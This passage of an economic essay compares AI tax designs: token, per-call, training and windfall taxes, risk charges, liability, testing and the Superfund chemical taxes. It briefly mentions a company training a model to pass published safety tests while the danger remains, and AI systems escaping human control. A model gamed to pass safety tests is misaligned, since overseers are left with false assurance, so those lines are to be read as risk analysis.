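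Casar suggests adjusting the rate to meet the goal, using the Universal Service Fund as a model. The fund subsidises service for low-income households, among others, through a charge on telephone companies, which the government resets every quarter to raise the required sum. But the charge rose from under 6% of the taxed revenue in 2000 to more than 35% in 2025, as spending grew and companies earned less from the long-distance calls in its base. A token tax could also need ever higher rates to meet its goal if customers moved to AI services outside the base.

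According to PRIA, the House bill would cover large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products build on, and would exclude some research and nonprofit uses. The bill has a special rule for open-weight models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can run them. The company deploying such a model would pay the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. If two insurers ran the same open-weight model on their own servers, one to replace its claims staff and the other to offer customers a new service, only the first would owe tax. Both insurers would therefore have an incentive to describe their projects as new services.

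These exclusions probably cost Reyes little revenue at first, since nonprofits and companies running their own models are a small part of what she wants to tax. They are a bigger problem for Holm. A research exemption might cover the biology laboratory whose use of AI worries him most, and the tax would miss somebody who downloads a model to plan an attack, because that person isn't using it to reduce workforce costs.

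### Percentage rates and charges per token

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that about 3% of AI companies' revenue should go to the government. He has since argued more broadly that AI could produce "extreme levels of inequality" and that billionaires should support a good tax before they get "a bad version designed by a mob", as quoted in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

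In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a surcharge of, for example, 10% on token charges, and says his company would be willing to pay it. The money would go into a fund that could be spent only on displaced workers. Congress would decide later how to help them, because nobody yet knows which industries will lose jobs or when.

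He chose 10% because he puts employers' payroll taxes at about that level. Suppose a firm can pay a worker $60,000 or pay a third as much, $20,000, for AI that does the same job. If the government adds a 10% tax to wages alone, the worker costs $66,000 and the AI costs about 30% as much, so the tax makes automation slightly more attractive. A 10% surcharge on the AI brings the ratio back to a third. Casar also objects to leaving automation untaxed, but his 3% rate would remove only about 30% of the advantage.

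Taxing the worker and the AI at the same 10% rate makes the tax system neutral between them, but it doesn't replace the lost revenue. When the firm automates the job, the government loses $6,000 in payroll tax and gains $2,000 from the surcharge. To break even on payroll tax, it would have to raise the surcharge to 30%, which would push firms towards keeping workers even when AI could do the job at lower cost. Even then, the government would not recover the income tax the worker used to pay.

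The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens, to raise about $10 billion a year. Raising that much at 50 cents would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens, and a lower charge would require more. If customers spend $100 billion on those 20 quadrillion tokens, the average price is $5 per million, and a 50-cent charge is equivalent to Weinberg's 10%. The two taxes raise different amounts once prices fall. The table does not account for any drop in use caused by the tax.

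| Proposal | Price $5 per million | Price $2.50, same number of tokens | Price $2.50, twice as many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill or Amodei, 3% of revenue | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Weinberg, 10% surcharge | $10 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Cuban, 50 cents per million | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |

A per-unit charge protects Reyes from falling prices, but it takes a larger share of the price of cheap models. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens is 2.5% of a $20 price, 12.5% of a $4 price, and 100% of a 50-cent price. If the $20 price halves four times, the charge rises from 2.5% to 40% of the price without a vote in Congress. Because the efficiency loss grows with the square of the rate, the charge would need regular cuts.

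A flat charge per token also taxes some tasks at a much higher rate than others. Providers usually charge less for input tokens, which a model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes. Suppose a model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Summarising a long report might take 100,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The customer pays 42 cents, and a charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds 5 cents, or 12%. Writing a long story from a short prompt might take 100 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. The customer pays 20 cents, and the charge adds half a cent, or 2.5%. This difference makes sense for raising revenue only if people who want summaries are much less likely to give them up when prices rise than people who want stories.

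Companies' tokens also differ, as Wamhoff and colleagues noted, which causes similar trouble. Suppose one model splits a document into 1,000 tokens at $5 per million and its rival splits it into 1,250 tokens at $4 per million, so that both charge half a cent. A per-unit charge taxes the rival 25% more for the same work, while a percentage tax treats them equally. A company could also avoid a per-unit charge by packing text into fewer tokens, as Irwin and colleagues expect, or by billing by the page or completed task instead. If it changed its billing, an auditor would have to reconstruct a token count that the company no longer needed for its own business. Under a percentage tax, the auditor can start from invoices, and the main dispute is over bundles like the $30 office suite.

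A percentage rate is therefore the better choice for Reyes. Holm has one good reason to prefer a fixed sum, because a dangerous request is no less harmful when its price falls. But he would want a fixed sum per unit of danger, and tokens measure danger poorly. A thousand tokens from a model that can plan a laboratory procedure may add far more risk than a million from one that can't, and the more capable model may need fewer tokens to finish the same task.

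### How much use a tax would cost

Reyes hopes people will keep using AI when she taxes it. Two studies from 2025 give very different impressions of how much price affects use. *State of AI*, by the model marketplace OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, compared prices and use across models in a dataset of more than 100 trillion tokens. A 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which implies an elasticity of about 0.06. Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated short-run elasticities slightly above 1 and described them as preliminary.

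The OpenRouter figure is probably too low to use for tax policy. Expensive models tend to be better, and customers use them heavily for that reason, so a comparison between models can make customers look indifferent to price when they aren't. To predict how they would respond to a tax, Reyes needs to know how much their usage changes when the price of the same model changes.

An elasticity estimated from price changes for a single model is likely to overstate the response to a tax on the whole market, because customers can switch to another model when only one price rises. Suppose a model has 100 equally heavy users and raises its price by 10%. Eleven leave, of whom eight go to a rival and three stop using AI. The elasticity is 1.1 for that model but 0.3 for AI use as a whole. If a tax raises the price of every model by 10%, users can't avoid it by switching, and use might fall by only about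 3%.

That reassurance applies only if the tax covers the whole market. If the rival's model is outside the base, the treasury loses the revenue from the eight who switch as well as from the three who quit. The House bill could have this problem with smaller models and with open-weight models that companies run themselves.

Customers can also switch to a cheaper model that is still taxed. A 10% tax widens the price gap between a $20 model and a $4 one from $16 to $17.60. A customer who switches may use just as many tokens but spend 80% less, in which case a percentage tax would raise 80% less from that customer and a per-token charge would raise the same amount as before.

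People usually respond more to a price change over several years, because they have time to find alternatives. A firm that has built its software around one provider may be unable to switch this month but able to move to a small model on its own servers next year. But the response could also weaken over time. A company that has dismissed its customer-service staff can't easily go back to using people, so it may keep using AI despite a higher tax. Estimates from 2025 can't show whether the response will strengthen or weaken, because most firms had not yet reorganised around AI.

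At the rates in these proposals, the uncertainty matters less than one might expect. Take the $100 billion market again, with the linear demand used earlier:

| Tax rate | Revenue if elasticity is 0.06 | Revenue if elasticity is 1.1 | Efficiency loss if elasticity is 0.06 | Efficiency loss if elasticity is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2.99 billion | $2.90 billion | $3 million | $50 million |
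| 10% | $9.9 billion | $8.9 billion | $30 million | $550 million |
| 40% | $39 billion | $22 billion | $480 million | $8.8 billion |

If Reyes is wrong about elasticity by a factor of almost 20, she still raises nearly the same amount at a 3% rate, but the mistake costs her $17 billion at 40%. The low starting rates are therefore fairly safe. The danger is an automatic formula that could push the rate much higher during a long period of unemployment.

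### Would the tax slow AI down or send it abroad?

Casar expects critics to say that his tax will slow the adoption of AI, and replies that this is "a feature as much as a bug" because it would give workers more time to adapt. But the two elasticities imply that a 3% tax would reduce use by only 0.2% to 3.3%, which a small cut in token prices would reverse. To delay layoffs noticeably, the rate would have to be much higher than the bill's starting rate, and Casar would then face the conflict Gordon and Patel describe between slowing AI and taxing it.

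Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that if America taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". He would rather see decisions about AI made in the United States than in China. Casar answers that he has no interest in a "race to the bottom" in which American and Chinese workers both lose. That is a reason to accept some loss of competitiveness, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be.

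The answer depends largely on where the tax applies. If it applies where the customer is, a foreign provider selling to Americans pays the same rate as a Californian one, and American providers pay nothing on their exports. Moving the company or its computers abroad then saves no tax. If it applies where the provider is, an American company is at a disadvantage in every foreign market, and perhaps at home as well. Value-added taxes (VAT), the sales taxes most rich countries use, apply where the customer is for this reason. A tax designed the same way would meet much of Rounds's objection, though a foreign seller with no office in the country may be difficult to audit.

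Taxes on data centres cannot escape the problem so easily, because they apply to a building in a particular place. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes two. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon has drafted a tax on the gross receipts of American data-centre operators. Representative Andrea Salinas, also of Oregon, has introduced a bill to charge data centres with more than a megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies a base of 176 billion kilowatt-hours.

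Electricity has a clear advantage over tokens as a tax base because no company can redefine a kilowatt-hour. But a company can build its next data centre in another country and serve American customers from there. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, makes this objection to blocking data centres, and writers at the Tax Foundation make a similar one to Wyden's plan to end tax breaks for them. Lincicome would start by removing the existing subsidies, because he predicts that demand will be enough to get data centres built without them. An electricity tax also applies to training and any ordinary computing in the same building, not just to AI use.

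Others think it is too early for any special tax. Alex Muresianu, a Tax Foundation analyst, told Roll Call that the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared now looked less likely. Casar replies that he would rather prepare for a crisis that never comes than be unprepared for one that does. A low rate with an unemployment trigger is a reasonable way to prepare, since it lets the government build the collection system before it needs much money. Weinberg's 10% fund would cost more, because customers would pay the full rate from the first day, even if few people turned out to need help.

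The most persuasive objection to a token tax is that money for displaced workers doesn't have to come from AI. Leddy reports that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, where Wamhoff and colleagues work, would rather tax capital gains as they build up or when owners pass them to heirs. The Tax Foundation writers prefer taxing profits. Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans a stake in the companies, according to Osmonbekov. When DealBook asked Casar why he didn't just raise corporate taxes, he said that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a token tax grows with the problem. But Congress could tie a corporate or consumption tax to unemployment just as easily. A token tax has an advantage if AI replaces workers while the companies selling it are still losing money. Otherwise, Casar's case rests more on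 who ought to pay than on which base raises money at the lowest cost.

### Taxing consumers and sparing businesses

DealBook also raised the objection that tokens are an input to other businesses. The standard version of this objection comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who proved in 1971 that a government with a full set of taxes on what consumers buy and sell should not also tax trade between businesses, even when it cares about inequality.

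Suppose a bank can process a loan application with AI for $1.00 or with older software for $1.05, so it chooses AI. A 10% token tax raises the cost of AI to $1.10, and the bank goes back to the older software. It now uses five cents more of the economy's resources for each application, and the government collects nothing. If the government put a small tax on the loan instead, the bank would owe it whichever method it used. The bank would therefore keep using AI, leaving more output for customers, workers and the treasury to share.

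Taxes on inputs can also compound. If a software firm pays 10% on tokens, includes that cost in the price of an AI service, and sells the service to a hospital, a second 10% tax on the sale is charged partly on the first tax. Products with the same AI content would carry different amounts of tax depending on how many companies had handled them, and firms would have a reason to merge to avoid the extra tax. A VAT prevents this by letting each business reclaim the tax on its purchases, so only the final consumer bears it.

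Korinek and Lockwood therefore accept a token tax only on final use, as one way to collect a consumption tax through existing VAT or sales-tax systems. They place it in a future "post-labor economy" in which AI has greatly reduced what governments can collect from wages. A consumption tax is attractive in that economy because it reaches people who live on wealth. Someone who owns shares and earns no wages pays no payroll tax, but pays consumption tax whenever they spend. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. It doesn't penalize saving, because someone who waits a year to spend faces the same rate.

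They would tax AI capital directly only at a later stage, if autonomous AI systems used a growing share of the economy's resources without producing anything that people consume. A consumption tax would then miss much of what the systems produced. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. Before that stage, they think a tax on computing power would mainly discourage useful investment.

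If Reyes follows this advice with a token tax alone, she loses most of her tax base. Suppose businesses buy $80 billion of the $100 billion of AI services and consumers buy the rest, with a demand elasticity of 0.5 for both. A 10% tax on everyone raised $9.5 billion. To raise that from consumers alone, she would need a rate of about 78%, and the efficiency loss would rise from $250 million to about $3 billion. A low tax on consumption in general could raise the same sum with a much smaller efficiency loss. It would also tax the value that businesses get from AI, through the loans, haircuts and insurance policies that consumers buy. Korinek and Lockwood's argument therefore supports a broad consumption tax that includes AI.

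The American proposals instead focus on business use. Casar's bill taxes sales to businesses, and his article asked for a higher rate on big corporations than on individual users. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, wants a token tax on commercial use to pay for apprenticeships, Roll Call reports. Taxing business use makes sense if the purpose is to make firms hesitate before replacing workers. As a way to raise money, it has the costs that Diamond and Mirrlees identified, though at 3% they would be small. Their result also assumes that the government can tax consumer goods and profits as it likes. The United States has no federal VAT, so a tax on business inputs might still be the best one Congress can pass.

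Neither approach suits Holm. A tax on final consumers would exempt a company running thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). A tax on commercial use would cover the company but exempt a private individual asking for help with a pathogen.

Korinek and Lockwood say in a footnote that their paper covers raising revenue and leaves out taxes that steer behaviour, including those aimed at existential risk. They are therefore not arguing against a charge on dangerous business use. The case for not taxing business inputs depends on the price of the input covering the full cost of using it, which was not true of the coal in Pigou's smoky factory.

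Reyes and Holm therefore need different refund rules. Suppose a delivery company buys $100 of agent services, on which Reyes charges a 10% consumption tax and Holm a $5 risk charge. The company should be able to reclaim Reyes's $10, because its customers will pay consumption tax on their deliveries, but not Holm's $5, because a company that got the money back would have no reason to run fewer risky agents.

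## The 2023 proposal to tax calls to language models: a base chosen for risk

The idea of a charge like the $5 that Holm refuses to refund is older than the token tax bills. In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen published a reader's email on his blog, Marginal Revolution. In *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)*, Slesinsky (2023) proposed a small tax on every call to a language model to make some kinds of experiment more expensive. The email did not mention public budgets or lost jobs.

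### A small fee on every call

Slesinsky considered chatting with a model fairly safe, because the model does nothing between messages and the person can take as long as they like to reply, or close the window. He worried about people who had begun to run models automatically, with a program that feeds each answer back in as the next request without anyone reading the answers. He compared his tax to a Tobin tax, a proposed small charge on every currency exchange. A tourist who changes money once would hardly notice the charge, but a speculator who trades hundreds of times a day would pay it hundreds of times.

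Slesinsky gave no rate, but at 1 cent a call, for example, someone who sends 30 messages a day would pay 30 cents a day. A program that calls the model every two seconds makes 43,200 calls a day, which would cost its operator $432. The number of calls was therefore a proxy base for a lack of supervision. In 2023 it was a better proxy than the number of tokens, because a person who pastes a long report into a chatbot uses many tokens but makes only one call.

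The tax didn't seem necessary yet, because each call to GPT-4 already cost several cents. But Slesinsky expected prices to drop and wanted lawmakers to start early because tax policy takes time. He also liked that a government could count calls. Researchers were unlikely to agree on a single measure of machine intelligence, so he thought it would be harder to stop AI from getting smarter than to limit how people run it.

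His second idea was a minimum reaction time. He feared that models would respond to one another faster than people could follow, as in a "flash crash", when automated trading makes a market collapse within minutes. Stock exchanges have closing hours and circuit breakers that give people time to think. A delay of one second per call would barely bother somebody chatting, but a chain of 10,000 calls would take almost three hours. For Holm, one advantage of a delay over a tax is that a well-funded terrorist group can't pay to avoid it. But a delay would raise no revenue for Reyes, and users could avoid much of it by running many chains in parallel.

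### Taxing training instead

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, rejected most of this in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*. He argued that a typical call has a small everyday benefit and very little risk, while the greatest danger comes from training more capable models, which Slesinsky's tax would not cover. The tax would mostly discourage harmless use, as the uniform levy did in the invented market.

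The tax could also push people towards stronger models. Suppose a small model finishes a job in ten calls at 0.2 cents each, for a total of 2 cents, and a more powerful model needs one call that costs 5 cents. With a tax of 1 cent a call, the small model costs 12 cents and the powerful one 6, so the customer switches. Mowshowitz also expected people to build the loop into a single call, so that a program could do the same unsupervised work and pay the tax only once.

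He doubted that any reasonable rate would stop a dangerous automated project, because calls would rarely be its main cost. A fee high enough to deter one would be prohibitive for everyone else. He also doubted that enforcement would work, because tax authorities work far too slowly to stop an AI system that has escaped human control, and other countries might refuse to collect the tax. Much of the risk may also come from unbilled use, such as developers' internal work and models that people run on their own machines, or from a few rare queries.

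Mowshowitz would tax training runs, with the tax rising faster than the size of the run. If it grew with the square of the computing power, the tax on a run ten times as large would be a hundred times as high. Large runs are easier to find than individual calls, and an inspector who finds a model in use can ask whether its developer paid. If a government also wanted to tax use, he would make the charge proportional to computing power, so that packing more work into each call would not reduce the tax.

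The two proposals address different dangers. A training tax can discourage a company from building a model that thieves might copy, but once paid, it gives nobody a reason to supervise the model more closely. Slesinsky's fee encourages closer supervision but does not discourage a company from building such a model.

Both proposals are now largely of historical interest, because AI systems no longer work the way they did in 2023. Running a model in a loop was an experiment then, but companies now sell agents that do it as ordinary products. Since late 2024, developers have also moved much of the loop inside the call. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1, write out long working before they answer, so one call can contain thousands of tokens that no person reads. Mowshowitz predicted this change as a way to avoid the tax, but it happened without one. The number of calls is therefore a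 much weaker measure of supervision than it was. Training is a weaker proxy too, since the same trained model can solve harder problems if its user pays for more thinking. The price of work at GPT-4's level has also fallen steeply, as Slesinsky expected, so cost limits the use of models in loops less than it did.

### What a risk charge might cost

Neither of them proposed a rate for a tax on use. Holm could try to calculate one by dividing the expected loss from a catastrophe by the number of tokens people use in a year. The table does this for a loss of $10 trillion and the 20 quadrillion tokens implied by Cuban's proposal. The probabilities and the size of the loss are invented.

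| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Expected loss per year | Charge per million tokens | Share of a $5 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | 5 cents | 1% |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | 50 cents | 10% |
| 1% | $100 billion | $5 | 100% |

The middle row gives the same charge as Cuban's upper limit, which he chose to raise money. That match depends on the probability assumed in the row, and nobody knows whether the first row or the last is closer to the truth. The match therefore doesn't show that one levy can both raise money and price catastrophic risk.

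Even with the right probability, the table would give the wrong charge, because dividing total risk by total tokens gives the average damage per token instead of the marginal damage.

Suppose that 90% of the $1 billion in the first row comes from the risk of theft, which doesn't depend on use. Only $100 million then varies with use, so the marginal damage averages half a cent per million tokens instead of 5 cents. If one token in every 100,000 accounts for all of that damage, the right charge is $500 per million on those tokens and nothing on the rest.

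A charge equal to the average damage can also be too low. If the danger comes from agents interacting with one another, doubling their number might quadruple the risk. When risk grows with the square of use, the marginal damage is twice the average, so the charge in the first row should be 10 cents.

A loss of $10 trillion is also small compared with others considered in this debate. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so $10 trillion is equivalent to a million deaths. At that rate, the lives of all 340 million or so people in the United States are worth about $3,400 trillion. A 0.1% yearly chance that they all die is an expected loss of $3.4 trillion a year, or $170 per million tokens. A tax at that level would be 34 times the assumed price and would close the market.

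### How much to spend on safety

The Stanford economist Jones (2025) takes up a related question that is easier to answer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* assumes that companies will develop AI and calculates how much of a country's income should go to making it safer. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP (the economy's yearly output) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

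The best amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's formula is:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts the value of life at about 180 years, which is $10 million divided by $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the country should spend a little under 2% of its income.

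His full model gives a much larger figure. It assumes a single moment of danger ten years from now, with a 1% chance of extinction if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one full year of GDP would remove half of the removable part. People care only about their own lives, not about future generations. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

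The answer is much larger than 2% mainly because these assumptions imply an effectiveness of about 0.28, not 0.01. Jones chose the effectiveness figures instead of estimating them from evidence, and the answer depends heavily on them. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share would fall to 5.9% of GDP. If people also valued one future generation as large as today's population, it would rise to 29.5%.

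To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0 and 2% along with the other main assumptions. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations the country should spend at least 1%, but in 33% it should spend nothing, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. At a risk of 0.1%, for example, his other baseline assumptions imply no spending. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average best share rose to 20.7%, and the proportion of simulations with no spending fell to 13%.

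Holm can't get a tax rate from these results. In Jones's model the danger depends on how much people spend on safety, not on how much they use AI, so using another million tokens doesn't add to it. The results matter more to Reyes, because somebody has to pay for the safety work. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, almost three times the $100 billion market in the earlier examples. A programme on that scale would need a very broad tax base, probably much broader than AI. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and spend the money on safety research, but he doesn't work out an answer.

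### Paying after the harm

Holm would not need to estimate the damage in advance if the law made companies pay for the harm they caused. In 2011, the legal economist Steven Shavell compared this approach, liability, with corrective taxes. A tax set in advance gives the right incentive only if the government can observe everything that affects the expected harm. Suppose two companies each buy a billion tokens, and only one of them has staff watching its agents. A token tax charges them the same, but under liability the careless company can expect to pay more, even if the government never inspects it. The weakness Shavell saw in liability is that people who cause harm are not always sued.

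They may also be unable to pay, as in the earlier example of a $500 billion firm and a $10 trillion loss. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine this problem in a model with one AI developer. The developer chooses how far a new product departs from existing technology, and products that depart further have more uncertain side effects. It can test the product on a small group before releasing it to everybody. Without regulation, the developer takes too much risk because it considers only the harm it would suffer as one person and ignores the harm to everybody else.

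Full liability solves the problem in this model because it makes the developer count all the damage. But if the law caps liability at the product's revenue, a developer that earns $1 billion from the product pays the same for a $1 billion harm as for a $1 trillion one. It will then release some products too early and choose designs that are too risky.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that compulsory testing undoes most of the damage caused by the cap. A test reveals the harm before full release, and if the harm is greater than the revenue, the developer can't make money from the product and withdraws it, so the cap no longer affects the decision. The only drawback is that the public waits longer for products that didn't need a test.

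This solution works only if the test reveals the harm. If one user in a million would try to build a weapon, a test on 1,000 people will almost certainly find nothing. Testers could look for the danger by trying to misuse the product, but they would have to guess what a determined attacker might try.

### When developers think their products are safe

In a May 2026 version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) conclude that corrective taxes fail for another reason: developers and governments disagree about the danger. Suppose a product is worth $1 billion to its customers. The government thinks the product has a 1% chance of doing $200 billion of harm, an expected loss of $2 billion. The developer puts the chance at 0.1%, an expected loss of $200 million. Even if it had to pay for all the harm, the developer would expect to gain $800 million and would release the product. By the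 government's estimate, society's expected net loss would be $1 billion.

The government could instead charge its own estimate of $2 billion before release, and the developer would give up. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a tax can produce the best outcome, but only if the government adjusts it to the developer's beliefs. Developers would then have a reason to lie about their beliefs, because more pessimistic developers would pay less.

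Their equations suggest that this is a smaller problem for Holm than it seems. The adjustment has two parts. The first corrects for harm that the developer expects to suffer itself, and it disappears if the developer would suffer none. The second corrects the size of the test, because an optimistic developer expects good news from a test, values it too highly and includes too many people. If the developer bears none of the harm, the government can get the decision on full release right by charging its own estimate of the harm, without knowing what the developer thinks, although the test will still be the wrong size.

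The estimate is still the hard part. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a two-stage rule. The regulator first allows immediate release or orders a limited test, then uses the results to decide whether the product can stay on the market. Financial regulators already run similar tests. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. Developers can also limit a release voluntarily, and the paper cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model while the company learned about the risks.

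The 2023 version found that government approval was not enough, while the 2026 version finds that it is, probably because the two versions let the developer choose different things. In the 2023 version, the developer chose how novel to make its product, and approval at the end did not stop it from aiming for something too risky. The main model in the 2026 version starts with a finished product, so the regulator needs to control only testing and release. Real regulators face both problems, which is a reason for Holm to keep some financial penalty alongside the approval process.

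Testing also helps only if the government can act on the results. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study irreversible harm in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, as Guerreiro and colleagues describe it, society gradually learns how likely a disaster is, whatever companies do. Since a disaster can't be undone, it is worth delaying adoption to learn more first. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that treating every industry alike helps but is generally not enough to produce the best outcome. For Holm, this supports a charge that starts high for the most dangerous uses and falls if the evidence is reassuring.

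### Choosing between a tax and a limit

Slesinsky's minimum delay limits how much a model can do in a given time, while his fee puts a price on it. Economists usually compare the two approaches with a rule from Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A government that sets a tax knows the price but not how much people will use, whereas one that sets a limit knows the amount of use but not what the limit will cost people. The better choice depends on whether unexpectedly high use or an unexpectedly costly limit would do more harm.

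Suppose the government wants companies to run 100 agents. It expects the hundredth agent to be worth $5 to its owner and to do $5 of damage. Each additional agent is worth 10 cents less than the one before. The government then discovers that every agent is worth $1 more than it thought. With a tax of $5 per agent, companies keep adding agents until they have 110. With a limit of 100, they still run 100.

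If the damage rises steeply, with each extra agent doing 50 cents more damage than the one before, the best number of agents is now just under 102. The limit is nearly right, and the tax allows far too many. The loss to society is about $21 under the tax and less than $1 under the limit. If each extra agent does only 2 cents more damage than the one before, the best number is about 108, and the loss is about 17 cents under the tax and about $4 under the limit.

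Weitzman's general result can be written as:

advantage of a tax = variance × (v − d) / 2v²

Here v is how fast the value of an extra unit falls, d is how fast the damage from an extra unit rises, and the variance measures how uncertain the government is about the value. A tax is better when v is larger than d. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that a small mistake in the price causes a large mistake in the quantity when firms' costs are relatively flat.

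A limit is safer than a tax if there is a number of unsupervised agents beyond which nobody could regain control, because the damage would rise very steeply near that number. A tax is better if each request adds the same small risk regardless of the others. If any amount of a certain use is too dangerous, as in the invented market, the best limit is zero, so Holm needs a ban.

Under Weitzman's rule, uncertainty about the damage favours neither a tax nor a limit unless it is correlated with uncertainty about the value of use. The two are probably correlated for AI, because a more capable model is worth more to its customers and may also be more dangerous. Under a fixed tax, people would use AI more when each use became riskier, and a limit would prevent that increase.

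### How close the tax base should be to the harm

Faivre and Cen argue that a tax is better suited to correcting harm the closer its base is to the harmful activity, and better suited to redistributing gains or paying regulators the closer its base is to profits or revenue. They add that a corrective tax should fall on something the taxpayer can still reduce. For example, a company can run fewer agents next month, but it can't undo last year's training run.

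Like Mowshowitz, they point out that a tax on tokens or calls puts a price on customers' use of models but misses most of the training that produces them. The tax could also encourage companies to build their own systems to avoid paying for calls, although they think few companies outside the AI industry would do this if the rate were low, because building a model is expensive.

The 2023 proposal departs from its own principle on catastrophic and biological risks. For these, it suggests taxes on excess or windfall profits, meaning profits above a normal level. It argues that large models can do both good and harm and that nobody can prevent every harmful use, so the government should at least collect money from the companies that gain most from building them. It also considers targeting models above a certain size, but argues that companies would redesign their products to stay just below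 the threshold. It concedes that a windfall tax doesn't distinguish good uses from bad ones or price any particular harm at the margin.

An example shows how serious that concession is. Suppose a company makes $10 billion of excess profit and could spend $1 billion protecting its model from theft. The protection would bring in $800 million of extra business, so the company would lose $200 million on it. A 50% windfall tax would halve both the cost and the extra income, so the company would still lose $100 million after tax and still wouldn't buy the protection, however much a theft might harm other people.

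Holm therefore gains nothing directly from a windfall tax. The tax suits Reyes better, for the reason Gordon and Patel gave, as long as the government can identify the windfall.

Faivre and Cen also suggest something that would give Holm more: lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on published tests of safety, among other things. Suppose the company's windfall tax rate would fall from 50% to 45% if it protected its model. Without the protection, it keeps $5 billion of its $10 billion profit. Protection lowers its pre-tax profit to $9.8 billion but lets it keep $5.39 billion, so it buys the protection. Reyes then collects $4.41 billion instead of $5 billion.

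The discount affects the company's decision because it depends on something the company can change. But it rewards only what the test measures, so a company might train its model to pass while leaving the danger much as it was. Faivre and Cen warn that governments would have to keep updating the tests to prevent this. The size of the discount would also depend on profit instead of risk. A company with $1 billion of excess profit would save only about $50 million by passing, far too little to persuade it to spend $1 billion on protection, even if its model were just as dangerous as a more profitable company's.

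## The US Superfund taxes: taxing raw chemicals or taxing hazardous waste

In 1980 the US Congress was creating a $1.6 billion fund, soon called the Superfund, to clean up abandoned toxic waste sites where nobody responsible could pay. It had to choose between taxing companies on the hazardous waste they disposed of, which was closer to the harm, and taxing crude oil and chemical feedstocks, which was easier to collect. Feedstocks are the basic chemicals that factories turn into other products, creating waste in the process.

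A Senate committee preferred taxing chemical feedstocks to taxing hazardous waste, according to *State Experiences With Taxes on Generators or Disposers of Hazardous Waste* (1984), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office. Fewer than 1,000 companies would pay a feedstock tax, compared with 260,000 for a waste tax. Nearly all hazardous waste came from the taxed chemicals, and the committee expected the tax to be passed on through prices to every industry that used them. Congress agreed, and planned to raise seven eighths of the fund from taxes on oil and feedstocks and the rest from general revenue.

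### A tax on 42 chemicals

The tax was 0.79 cents per barrel of crude oil and between 22 cents and $4.87 per ton for each of 42 chemicals. To set these rates, Congress started with the sum it needed. It then assigned 65% of the burden to petrochemicals, 20% to inorganic chemicals and 15% to oil, in proportion to each group's waste at known sites, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Superfund Revenue Act of 1985* (1985). No chemical's rate could exceed 2% of its wholesale price.

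The rates therefore followed the quantity of waste much more closely than its danger. Mercury and arsenic were taxed at $4.45 a ton, slightly less than butane at $4.87. Carlson and Bausell (1987), in *Financing Superfund*, object that two chemicals that produced equal amounts of waste could be taxed the same even if one was far more dangerous.

The tax was easy to collect. About 600 firms paid it, and ten of them paid almost half. According to the IRS's *Environmental Taxes, 1981-84*, petrochemicals accounted for about two thirds of the tax companies owed on oil and feedstocks, close to the share Congress had planned. But by September 1984, with a year left to run, the taxes had raised only $863 million of the $1.38 billion Congress wanted.

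Reyes would probably have accepted that. Holm would have complained that the tax gave factories little reason to handle their waste better. Suppose two factories each buy 1,000 tons of benzene at a price that includes $4.87 of tax per ton. Both bear $4,870 of tax, even if one recycles its waste and the other buries 100 tons of it. Under a waste tax of $25 a ton, the second factory would owe $2,500 and the first would owe nothing.

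### A small federal tax on waste

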